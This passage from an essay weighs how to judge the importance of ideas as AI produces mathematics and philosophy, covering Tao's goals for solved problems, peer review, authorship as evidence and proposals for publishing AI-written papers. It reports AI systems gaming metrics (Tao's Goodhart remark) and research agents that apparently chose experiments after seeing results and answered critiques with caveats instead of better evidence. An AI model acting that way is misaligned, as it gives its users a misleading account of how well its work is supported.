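Another account appeals to explanatory depth. Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward proposed in 2003 that a generalisation is deeper if it holds under a wider range of changes. For example, a generalisation about how water's boiling point varies with air pressure is deeper than the generalisation that water boils at 100 °C, because it also holds on a mountain or in a pressure cooker.

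Neither depth nor unification matches importance very well. The orbit of a single asteroid is as shallow and isolated a fact as the number of grains on a beach, but it would matter enormously if the asteroid were going to hit the Earth. Unification can also go too far. In the 1960s and 1970s, mathematicians unified large parts of their subject by proving very general theorems. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at UCLA, says in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for ‘Good’ Mathematics?* that he thinks this brought huge advances but went a little too far from the problems that had given the subject its purpose. A defender of the objective accounts can reply that the asteroid matters only for practical reasons, and that depth and unification explain what matters to pure inquiry. That division is reasonable, but we would still need Kitcher's account to explain practical importance.

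Nick Treanor defends the simpler idea that inquiry aims at truth alone. The argument from trivial truths depends on assuming that the law of gravitation and the number of grains of sand contain equal amounts of truth, because each is one true statement. Treanor rejects this assumption. Someone who wants gold prefers a gold bar to a gold ring, even though each is one gold object. In the same way, someone who wants truth should prefer the law of gravitation if it contains more truth. The sand-counter's mistake is to collect statements that each contain very little truth.

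It is hard to say how much truth a statement contains. David Miller showed in the 1970s that counting a statement's mistakes gives different results depending on the words used. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann thinks it is cold, rainy and windy, and Ben thinks it is cold, dry and still, so Ann makes one mistake and Ben makes three. Now call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In this vocabulary, the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Ann thinks it is cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, so she makes three mistakes. Ben thinks it is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, so he makes one. The new words can describe everything the old ones can, but counting mistakes with them puts Ben closer to the truth than Ann.

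Treanor's defenders can plausibly say that being rainy is a more natural property than being Minnesotan, but they then need to explain naturalness by something other than what people find useful to talk about. With such an explanation, an AI system could in principle rank theorems without knowing anything about people, whereas on Kitcher's view it would have to know a great deal about them.

### What mathematicians want from a solved problem

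Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists about twenty qualities that mathematicians praise, including rigour, elegance and usefulness. In the Quanta interview he says people who pursue different qualities tend to end up admiring the same work, and he suspects there is "some platonic good mathematics" that they all approach by different routes.

The main example in the essay is Endre Szemerédi's 1975 theorem that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. Hillel Furstenberg proved it again in 1977 with methods from dynamical systems, and Timothy Gowers later proved it with a form of Fourier analysis. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, but the new proofs mattered because they connected separate fields, and Ben Green and Tao drew on them to show that the prime numbers also contain evenly spaced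 sequences of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29.

In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao is more cautious about ranking achievements today. He argues that nobody can grade an achievement objectively in isolation, because its value depends on what came before and what people do with it later. Base ten, for example, is useful largely because everyone uses it. This suggests a less Platonic explanation for the agreement he noticed earlier. Mathematicians may converge partly because they adopt the same ideas and then build on them.

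Tao lectured on these questions at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians and turned the lecture into an essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He asks readers to assume that AI systems will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. He gives five versions of the goal, and each of the first four leaves something out.

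| Goal | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Solve as many open problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands them |
| Also explain them clearly to other mathematicians | People can read them but do nothing with them |
| Also have the community digest and accept them | The results never reach the textbooks |
| Also work them into the definitive theory of the field | Tao offers this version as possibly final |

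For most of history, mathematicians could leave the later goals unstated. A person who solved a hard problem usually had to understand it, and in the process trained students and developed methods that others could use. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair proxy for those goals. Tao expects AI to break this connection. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI systems are very good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for, and their makers stand to profit from impressive results.

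Clear writing can also be a misleading goal. Human authors tend to slow down, apologise or change notation where they found an argument difficult, so readers can see where to concentrate. An AI system may remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration as a young man. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling with such papers, and eventually he sought them out.

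Tao considers the last goal the most valuable. Mathematicians reach it by restating a result in its natural generality, replacing its first proof with the best one, and connecting it to related results. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he argues that this work has practical value because engineers and physicists don't search recent journals, so most applications come only after a result reaches textbooks. AI systems also depend on this work, because they learned from those textbooks.

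Tao also suggests that journals reject a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. He warned in August that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody could explain. Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later. It meets the second goal in the table but not yet the third, so Tao's rule would keep it out of journals for now.

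Other mathematicians have publicly expressed similar views. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published in June, says that a proof should give people certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true, and that mathematicians should evaluate work by its "depth, difficulty, and significance". It warns that technology companies could lead the field to favour questions that suit machines over questions that experts consider important. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

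In September Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a more urgent letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful because solving one was a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. The signatories worry that if bare answers arrive rapidly, there will be no time for that work.

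These statements don't represent the views of all mathematicians. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that workshop participants disagreed about basic values. Some wanted formal proof to play a greater role in research and teaching, and others wanted it to play a smaller one. "Understanding" is also hard to define. Boston Review quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who admitted that saying mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics sounds almost circular. The same article quotes Marie-France Vignéras, who describes the moment of understanding as one direction becoming "more dense, or more luminous". Tao's proposed talk is a better test of understanding because the audience can see whether the speaker can answer their questions.

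### How a fast solution can remove value

The signatories argue that finding an answer sooner could leave people worse off, because they lose what they would have produced while looking for it. In his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao lists some of these by-products, including new techniques, follow-up questions, and authors who are better at solving problems than when they started.

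The usual example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. On the Quanta panel, Kontorovich said that nobody really cares whether the statement is true, but that attempts to prove it led to some of the most important discoveries in number theory. One was that factorisation can fail to be unique. Every whole number greater than 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. But if we also allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's theorem that wrongly assumed unique factorisation in a similar number system. Ernst Kummer's repair became a foundation of modern algebra. If Lamé and Kummer had been given a verified proof in 1840, they might never have studied factorisation in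 these number systems.

However, Harold Edwards, who wrote a well-known history of the theorem, argued that Kummer was mainly interested in a different problem and would probably have developed his theory anyway. We can't know what would have happened if the theorem had been proved quickly, so examples like this show how a by-product can arise, but not how often a quick solution would prevent one.

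Automating routine work may have similar drawbacks. Carl Friedrich Gauss compiled long tables of prime numbers by hand and noticed that the primes thin out in proportion to the logarithm. Kontorovich thinks Gauss might have missed the pattern if a machine had made the tables, but Kontorovich would still accept that trade to have the technology.

Speed can also change how people behave. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted a warning from Tao that AI users are using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Tao added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge effort to solve it first. Researchers may then stop sharing promising ideas. When Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released their work on fluid equations in September, Buckmaster described one of the papers as "AI slop", according to Mint. He said that he would have preferred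 to spend weeks making the AI-generated proofs readable, and blamed outside pressure for the haste.

People can still work on a problem after somebody solves it, as Furstenberg and Gowers did when they found new proofs of Szemerédi's theorem. The danger comes largely from incentives, because careers and prizes reward the first solution much more than the explanation that follows. Tao wants to change this by giving more credit for exposition, refereeing and textbooks. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician at LMU Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but complains that mathematicians built institutions that reward output and now blame machines for producing it efficiently.

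### The case for results

Many mathematicians react to a great theorem before they have understood its proof. Siobhan Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* quotes Kontorovich as saying that one of the proofs OpenAI released in October would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" if a human had done it. A problem that experts have failed to solve for decades is hard whoever solves it, so it would be odd to call the same solution a triumph from a graduate student but a mere proxy from a machine.

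Kontorovich's reaction is good evidence that the proof was a remarkable achievement. It is weaker evidence that results matter apart from understanding, since he had said on the July panel that theorems have no value except to the people who care about them. Mathematicians award medals for hard theorems partly because such theorems have usually brought new ideas. But AI proofs can bring new ideas too. Kontorovich also said on the panel that, about a week after OpenAI's system disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, human mathematicians used the ideas from its disproof to settle an unrelated question called the sum-product problem.

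Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote the other response Proofs and Prompts published. He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb completely. Nguyen sees verified machine proofs as another tool for mathematicians. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Finding longitude at sea was once a major scientific problem, and now anybody can read their position from a satellite receiver without knowing how it works.

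Plenty of examples from other sciences support this. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and researchers still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics work. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Biologists use its predictions widely, although the system does not explain how a protein physically folds. Kitcher's account can count both anaesthetics and AlphaFold's predictions as important because they serve practical interests. They are a problem only for the view that importance comes solely from understanding.

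In mathematics, Tao's observation about textbooks is a serious reply to Nguyen. A satellite receiver works for people who don't understand it because engineers who understood the theory designed it. However, this reply depends on people continuing to do the engineering. An AI system that designs a bridge or a code may be able to use a verified theorem that no person has understood. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that mathematics will prove its worth if scientists and engineers can use it to get more reliable results, and such a system might produce those results.

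The case for valuing results without understanding them is much weaker in philosophy. Suppose an AI system claims that a very large population of barely happy people is better than a small, very happy one, but gives an argument that nobody can follow. An engineer can test a bridge without understanding the theory behind it, but nobody can test this claim. Unless people have some other reason to trust the system, the claim is almost useless to them. An argument they can follow is useful even if they reject its conclusion, because they learn which assumptions led to it.

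Judging importance by human understanding also risks undervaluing ideas that people come to understand only later. In 1831 the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson reviewed a paper by Évariste Galois on which equations can be solved by formulas. Poisson could not follow the argument, and the French Academy of Sciences rejected the paper. Joseph Liouville published it in 1846, fourteen years after Galois died, and it became one of the foundations of modern algebra.

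Tao could answer that Liouville and others had to explain the paper before it could have much influence. But this changes the standard from what people understand now to what they could understand with enough effort. Referees can test current understanding by asking for a talk. Judging papers by what people could eventually understand is fairer to authors like Galois, but nobody knows in advance which obscure papers will be worth the effort. With hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts waiting, a reader who gives up on an unintelligible one may be repeating Poisson's mistake or may be avoiding a wasted year.

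### What each side would count as evidence

Those who judge importance by understanding would look at what happens after a problem is solved, such as whether people other than the original authors can explain the proof, apply its method elsewhere and ask new questions because of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some mathematicians think AI results have so far failed to open significant new areas of theory, which supports the letter. The sum-product result is evidence against this view, but it is a single case.

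A fairer test would compare problems solved by AI with problems solved by people, using two groups that experts had rated equally important and difficult beforehand. After ten years, researchers could see which group had led to more new techniques and textbook chapters. They would have to match the problems carefully, because AI systems have solved many questions that few people had ever tried. They could also track whether fields with many AI solutions kept attracting students who could explain the proofs and ask good new questions. If so, the signatories would have less reason to worry.

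People who judge ideas by their results would look for uses. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would support their view even if nobody could explain it, because it would establish the theorems that now assume the hypothesis. So would a machine-proved theorem that led to a better design or a successful prediction, whether or not the engineer had read the proof. Their case would be weaker if neither people nor machines used large collections of verified theorems.

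None of this would settle whether a theorem has value if nobody ever understands or uses it. Nguyen, who is inclined to Platonism, the view that mathematical truths exist independently of people, thinks there may be value in discovering them anyway. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, defines mathematics as a human practice. By that definition, a result that no person can use or understand may be correct, but finding it contributes nothing to mathematics.

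## Judging by expert opinion and by who the author is

A mathematician choosing five manuscripts out of several hundred would probably ask colleagues who know the relevant fields. Editors, funders and hiring committees do much the same. Expert opinion covers more kinds of idea than any other method. A proof checker cannot judge a clinical study and a laboratory cannot test a claim in moral philosophy, but almost any idea belongs to a subject that somebody has studied for years. That person can often say within a few days whether the idea is new, likely to be true and worth pursuing. The other methods need experts too. For example, a computer can check a formal proof, but people who know the subject still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

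Nobody is an expert on everything. A specialist in fluid equations may have no idea whether a new result in group theory matters, so "expert opinion" could be thousands of separate standards. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known reply to this difficulty in *The Republic of Science* (1962).

### How a community can share a standard

Polanyi thinks scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, its scientific value and its originality. They check plausibility first, because journals would otherwise fill up with the work of "cranks, frauds and bunglers". His example is a set of simple experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published in 1947. They seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could give it energies of up to a hundred electronvolts, far more than any chemical reaction releases. If true, the result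 would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi concludes that they missed nothing by ignoring it.

Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of theory, and the interest of the subject itself. A paper can make up for weakness in one of these with strength in another. Polanyi considers the inanimate things that physicists study much duller than living creatures, but physics makes up for this with great accuracy and broad theories. Originality is the degree of surprise that a discovery should cause among scientists. A discovery can be more original than it is valuable. The discovery of Neptune, for example, was daring and ingenious but had no great importance for theory.

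These criteria are in tension. Scientists who insist on plausibility and value tend to favour work that fits current beliefs, while those who prize originality reward dissent. A paper has to agree with most of what scientists believe to be taken seriously, but it has to disagree with some of it to be original. Polanyi offers no formula for balancing the criteria, and he thinks the tension keeps science both disciplined and able to change. The tension also helps explain why a program cannot find good ideas just by looking for surprising ones, since most surprising hypotheses are surprising because they are false.

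Polanyi's answer to the problem of specialisation is that, although nobody can judge more than a small part of science, most scientists can judge work somewhat outside their own specialty. An astronomer may be unable to assess a study of blood clotting, but can assess some work in physics. Some physicists can assess physical chemistry, some chemists biochemistry, and some biochemists the clotting study. If scientists in each field would notice when standards in neighbouring fields had become too lax, the astronomer has some reason to trust a medical journal without being able to judge anything in it. Polanyi calls the result an opinion "not held by any single human mind". He thinks it lets funders compare discoveries in fields as different as astronomy and medicine.

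Polanyi doesn't measure how closely the standards of distant fields match. Small differences between neighbours could add up along a chain, although most scientists belong to several chains and would notice some of them. Neighbours may also share a mistake, as geologists did about continental drift. Polanyi accepts that scientific opinion will sometimes suppress original work. Chemists dismissed his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, first published in 1914, and took decades to accept it. He still thought the risk worth taking, because he says that where no authoritative scientific opinion exists, reputations grow out of empty boasts and journals fill with trash.

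This is a good case for using experts, but it assumes they have time to look. Physicists could dismiss Rayleigh's experiments without investigating them because such claims were rare and the physicists' sense of plausibility was reliable. Moderators at arXiv used to sort papers quickly by how well the authors engaged with the relevant literature and methods. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an arXiv co-founder, a Cornell physicist, as saying that moderators often can't recognise poor AI-generated papers even by skimming the full text.

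### AI papers in blind review

Developers have tested their systems by sending the output to experts who didn't know where it came from. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The system had generated the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. One paper scored above the workshop's threshold for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as it had agreed with the organisers. Another company, Intology, reported that the main ACL conference on language processing had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

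These reviewers saw a finished paper and had perhaps a few hours to read it. They could judge whether the question was reasonable, whether the experiments seemed to address it and whether the conclusions followed, but they couldn't see which ideas the system had abandoned or how many papers it had written. The workshop was an easier test than the main conference. It invited papers about deep-learning methods that had failed in practice, and the paper that passed review reported such a failure. Sakana's own team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference.

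An acceptance therefore shows that some reviewers found no fatal fault in that paper. As Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, it is weak evidence of how often the system does good work, because a developer can generate papers cheaply and not disclose the rejected ones. Reviewers are often inconsistent, so suppose a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance. A developer who submits three such papers has about an even chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49), and a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three, so readers can allow for this, but they often can't with other announcements.

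### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. Each group wrote down its central question without hinting at promising approaches. An AI agent then had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for renting processors to write a paper answering it. Researchers from each group reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not have found the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

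One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model of spreadsheet-like tables no longer resemble its training data. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This work impressed the reviewers, who also noticed that the agents had begun with hypotheses much like their own.

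They nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it concluded that no signal from inside the model would work because the few it had tried did not. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found its choice of experiments "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had chosen them after seeing the results. Both found the writing almost impenetrable. They rated originality higher, giving the personas paper 3 out of 4 and the other 2 out of 4.

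The agents' activity logs show how some of these faults arose. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Both finished with more than half of their model budget left. A blind reviewer might have noticed the weak evidence but would not have known that the agent had the means to collect more.

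Africa and Nguyen were not neutral judges. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach to the question, and they co-wrote the study. But other evidence supports their verdict. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections. One was that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing else would work. The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them regardless of merit.

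Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this for the AI reviewer, which may have been rejecting everything, but it applies to the human reviewers too. A stricter test would give the same question to a second team of researchers and have the original authors review that team's paper and the AI's without knowing which was which. The study also covers only two questions, and the rejections are weak evidence about what later systems can do. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models.

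The reviewers' reasons are more useful than their scores. Someone who doubts Nguyen's impartiality can still ask whether a handful of failed signals supports a general conclusion. An expert who gives reasons can often help other people see a fault they would not have found themselves. If they had seen only a score of 1 out of 6, they would have had to rely on the reviewer's reputation.

### Why the author's identity is evidence

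In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that readers of philosophy have good reason to consider who wrote a text, which reviewers usually try to ignore. He says the fact that an expert human wrote a text is evidence that the view in it is worth thinking about, and better evidence than if a language model had written the same words. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes his post at length.

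Schwitzgebel accepts that two identical copies of an argument are equally sound. His claim about identical words concerns readers who have limited time and cannot fully check what they read. They need what he calls evidence about evidence, meaning some indication of whether the arguments are likely to be good. They could learn a lot from the author's name when deciding whether to start reading, or whether to trust a summary of a book they haven't read, but would learn little from it once they had understood and tested every step.

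A commenter on the post wrote that they used to assume a hard passage by a human philosopher made sense and was worth the effort of understanding. They had no such confidence in a hard passage by Claude. Readers who give up on such passages save time, but may occasionally miss a good idea, as Poisson did with Galois.

The effect can be large. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 5% are good, and its reader passes 80% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones. The reader will pass 40 of the 50 good papers and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so only about 30% of the papers that pass will be good. If 30% of the 1,000 papers are good instead, the same reader will pass 240 of the 300 good papers and 70 of the 700 bad ones, so about 77% of the papers that pass will be good.

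| Papers that are good | Good papers passed | Bad papers passed | Share of passed papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |

Suppose a reader checks two piles of papers with equal care, and one pile has a larger share of good papers. The same paper could appear in either pile, and the reader would pass it for the same reasons, but should be much more confident in it if it came from the better pile. If expert philosophers produce good papers more often than language models do, a reader who knows that an expert wrote a paper knows it came from the better pile.

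AI writing may also make the reader less accurate at judging papers. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace (*AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" when the underlying argument isn't quite there. If polish raised the share of bad papers that pass from 10% to 20%, 190 bad papers from the weaker pile would pass, and only about 17% of the papers passed from that pile would be good.

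Nobody has measured the actual shares of good papers, and they will change as AI systems change. Schwitzgebel's argument depends on his claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models, a claim that another commenter called anthropocentric self-satisfaction. If AI systems came to write better philosophy than most philosophers, readers using the same calculation should prefer the AI's work. The argument is also stronger for a known author than for people in general, because people wrote plenty of bad philosophy before language models existed, and a respected colleague's name is much better evidence of a paper's quality than human authorship alone.

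Another reason Schwitzgebel gives for people to write their own words is that agreeing with a sentence takes less thought than composing one. Experts also choose words partly through sensitivities they couldn't describe, so a philosopher who approves an AI draft may think it expresses exactly what they meant and not notice what a slightly different phrase has lost. He doesn't object to every use of AI in writing, and this reasoning would not apply to a philosopher who uses a model to find objections and then writes the paper unaided.

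### Whether publication makes the author irrelevant

Dale Miller, another philosopher, replied in the comments on the post that authorship matters most for a random unpublished paper on the internet. He thinks publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters who wrote it. If so, readers might want their emails to be written by humans without needing the same of journal articles.

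The invented numbers partly support him. Good papers pass a reader of the kind described above eight times as often as bad ones, so each pass multiplies the odds that a paper is good by eight. After two independent readers, 77% of the papers that pass from the weaker pile are good, compared with 96% from the better one. After three, the figures are 96% and more than 99%. The gap between the piles falls from 48 percentage points after one reader to 19 after two and 3 after three, so enough careful reviewing would make the author's identity almost irrelevant.

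Using several readers helps only if they make different mistakes. If the same fluent prose misleads all of them, the second and third add little. Some reviewers may also be asking the same few chatbots for their opinion, and three reports derived from one model are closer to one reading than to three. The reviewing rules for the 2027 ICLR conference required people to disclose any use of AI. *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, reports that such use was rampant. In the blog's view, nobody should have expected the disclosure rule to work.

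A commenter who signs as Grumpy Logician gave Miller a different answer. The commenter argued that published papers vary greatly in quality, even at top journals, and that an author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any referee, so the author's judgement is still useful after publication. Miller agreed that he would rather read a paper by a philosopher he respects, but he saw no clear reason to prefer a published paper by a stranger to one by an AI system. That seems right if the same reviewers were equally careful with both.

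### Whether anyone can tell who wrote it

Eli Alshanetsky, also a philosopher, agrees with Schwitzgebel that an expert's choice of words is valuable, but doubts that journals can require authors to choose their own words, because journals have no public method of verifying authorship. Editors who enforce such a rule have to rely on authors' promises and on their own sense of what sounds human, which favours people they already trust and undermines anonymous review. Plagiarism is different because an accuser can point to the copied text.

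Authors have little reason to disclose that they used AI. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, observes that journals increasingly ask authors to disclose AI help, while the profession thinks less of those who do, especially if the help was substantial. He proposes a separate venue where disclosure is compulsory. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cited research by He and Bu in which only 76 of about 75,000 papers disclosed any use of AI. The number written with AI help was almost certainly far higher.

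Detection software doesn't solve the problem. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer describes testing a popular detector on an essay of about 5,000 words that he says he wrote himself. The program classed the whole essay as entirely human but a section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written, both with high confidence. When he divided that section into smaller pieces, it classed some of them as human. One user's experiments don't give an error rate, but they show that the verdict can depend on how much of a text somebody pastes in.

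Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead when few authors use AI. Julian Nyarko ran the same program on articles in leading American law reviews. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026) reports that 9 of 273 articles from 2025 showed some sign of AI. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of human articles, about three of those nine would be false positives.

Experts also have trouble telling a philosopher's answers from a model's imitations. In the best-known test of this, in the early 2020s, Schwitzgebel and several collaborators trained a version of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model for each question without picking the best. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.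 Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to succeed 80% of the time. The 25 experts who took part succeeded 51% of the time. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than they chose Dennett's.

The experiment tested whether people could identify an author, and a convincing imitation of Dennett isn't necessarily good philosophy. The answers were also short, and experts might identify the author more accurately from a whole paper. But GPT-3 was far weaker than the models available to authors now, and it had learned to imitate one philosopher from his own books. Anyone who uses authorship as evidence has to allow for the chance that they have misidentified the author.

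Referees may be able to avoid the question in many cases. The philosopher Graham Harman, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), says that when he suspects AI wrote an article, it generally has faults for which he would reject it anyway. In one recent submission, at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms. But his experience covers only the articles that made him suspicious. A good AI-written article would be less likely to do so, and Schwitzgebel and Miller disagree about articles of that kind. E-International Relations' *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing* reports that the site sometimes published pieces that AI seemed to have partly written, because they contained worthwhile insights and nobody could prove that the authors had broken the rules.

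### Publishing AI papers with a human sponsor

*Publishing Robots*, by Rich Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, argues that journals should strongly consider an excellent philosophy paper even if an AI system wrote all of it. They think journals exist mainly to spread excellent work. In their example, Bob wakes to find he has written a superb paper in his sleep, and he says so in his cover letter. They expect most people would want the journal to publish it. If it doesn't matter that Bob was unconscious, they see little reason to reject an equally good paper because a machine wrote it.

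The example is persuasive partly because the paper in it is excellent and the editors already know this. Schwitzgebel is concerned with what happens before anyone knows whether a paper is good. If sleepwriters sent journals thousands of papers a week and most were nonsense, an editor would reasonably want to know which submissions came from people who were awake.

Eva and colleagues propose a Sponsorship Model, under which a journal would consider an AI-written paper only if at least one person vouched for it. For example, two logicians might ask an AI system to survey a large literature in an original way, then check the citations and arguments as they would their own. If they thought the result was excellent, they would submit it openly as AI work, and the journal would send it to referees as usual. Journals would also limit the number of AI papers, perhaps by letting each philosopher sponsor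 only one a year or by requiring three sponsors for each paper.

With the numbers from the earlier example, a sponsor as accurate as the journal's reader would raise the share of good papers from 5% to about 30%. The journal would then start from the same position as with the better pile in that example. A yearly limit on sponsorships would help because a sponsor with only one chance has a reason to choose carefully. It would also restore some of the deterrent that used to keep people from submitting work they hadn't thought about.

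The sponsor has to do a real review, though, and Schwitzgebel's warning about passive agreement applies here. Somebody who asked for the paper, likes its conclusion and reads it through once may approve nearly everything. If sponsors passed 80% of both good and bad papers, the share of good papers would stay at 5%. The scheme also doesn't stop anyone from submitting an AI-written paper as their own, which avoids both the limit and the stigma.

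*Philosophy & Public Affairs* tried something similar in 2026, when it knowingly published an article that was mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein says he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, much as a heavy-handed supervisor might with a doctoral student. The journal listed him as the sole author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements.

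Later the same month the journal banned AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the new policy, which associate editor Seth Lazar posted. It says that journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. Researchers have many other ways to share knowledge, but the profession has few other ways to find out who is good at producing it. Eva and colleagues had considered this use of journals and treated it as a problem for hiring committees. Lazar's reply is reasonable if committees have no better way to judge candidates. But the ban makes it harder to tell which AI-written papers are good, because readers who find one online won't have the journal's verdict.

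Other editors have drawn the opposite conclusion. A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* asks in the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Strokovna revija* why a journal should reject an article if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the required standard.

### When the author is part of the value

Some philosophers think the source of an idea matters for reasons other than evidence. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Dan Kaufman rejects the view that philosophy accumulates important truths. Philosophers have disagreed about free will and morality for millennia, he says, and theories return after supposedly being refuted. He considers philosophy closer to literature, where readers value the writer's voice and outlook. On this view, an AI-written essay would lack something readers value even if every sentence were true.

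One commenter replied that Kaufman had overlooked the questions that moved from philosophy into the sciences as people made progress on them, such as whether matter consists of atoms and whether living things need a designer. Another suggested that even where philosophers don't agree on truths, they accumulate results by learning which arguments fail and why. An AI system could contribute to that. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, also measure progress largely by how many philosophical truths philosophers come to know, though they allow for other definitions. Readers can accept parts of both views, since they may read one essay for its author's outlook and another to find out whether an argument works.

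The philosopher Ángel Pinillos challenges those who care about a paper's source. He imagines a medical journal that rejects a paper containing the cure for a deadly disease because AI wrote it. Everyone would call this a grave error, and he asks what makes philosophy different. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, reports that some philosophers answered by comparing their subject to a conversation or a game, which AI would spoil. Bloom is unconvinced. He thinks scholarship has objective value, and that scholars who could do better work with AI should give up the pleasure of doing it alone.

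Schwitzgebel's argument suggests a different answer, which doesn't require philosophy to be a game. Doctors can test the cure on patients, and after a successful trial nobody needs to know who wrote the paper. Most questions in moral philosophy can't be tested this way, so readers have to rely on their own assessment of an argument and on whatever they know about its author. If the author is an AI system, readers can't rely on a human expert's reputation and would have to consider how well the system has reasoned about other things.

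## Judging the reasoner when the answer cannot be checked

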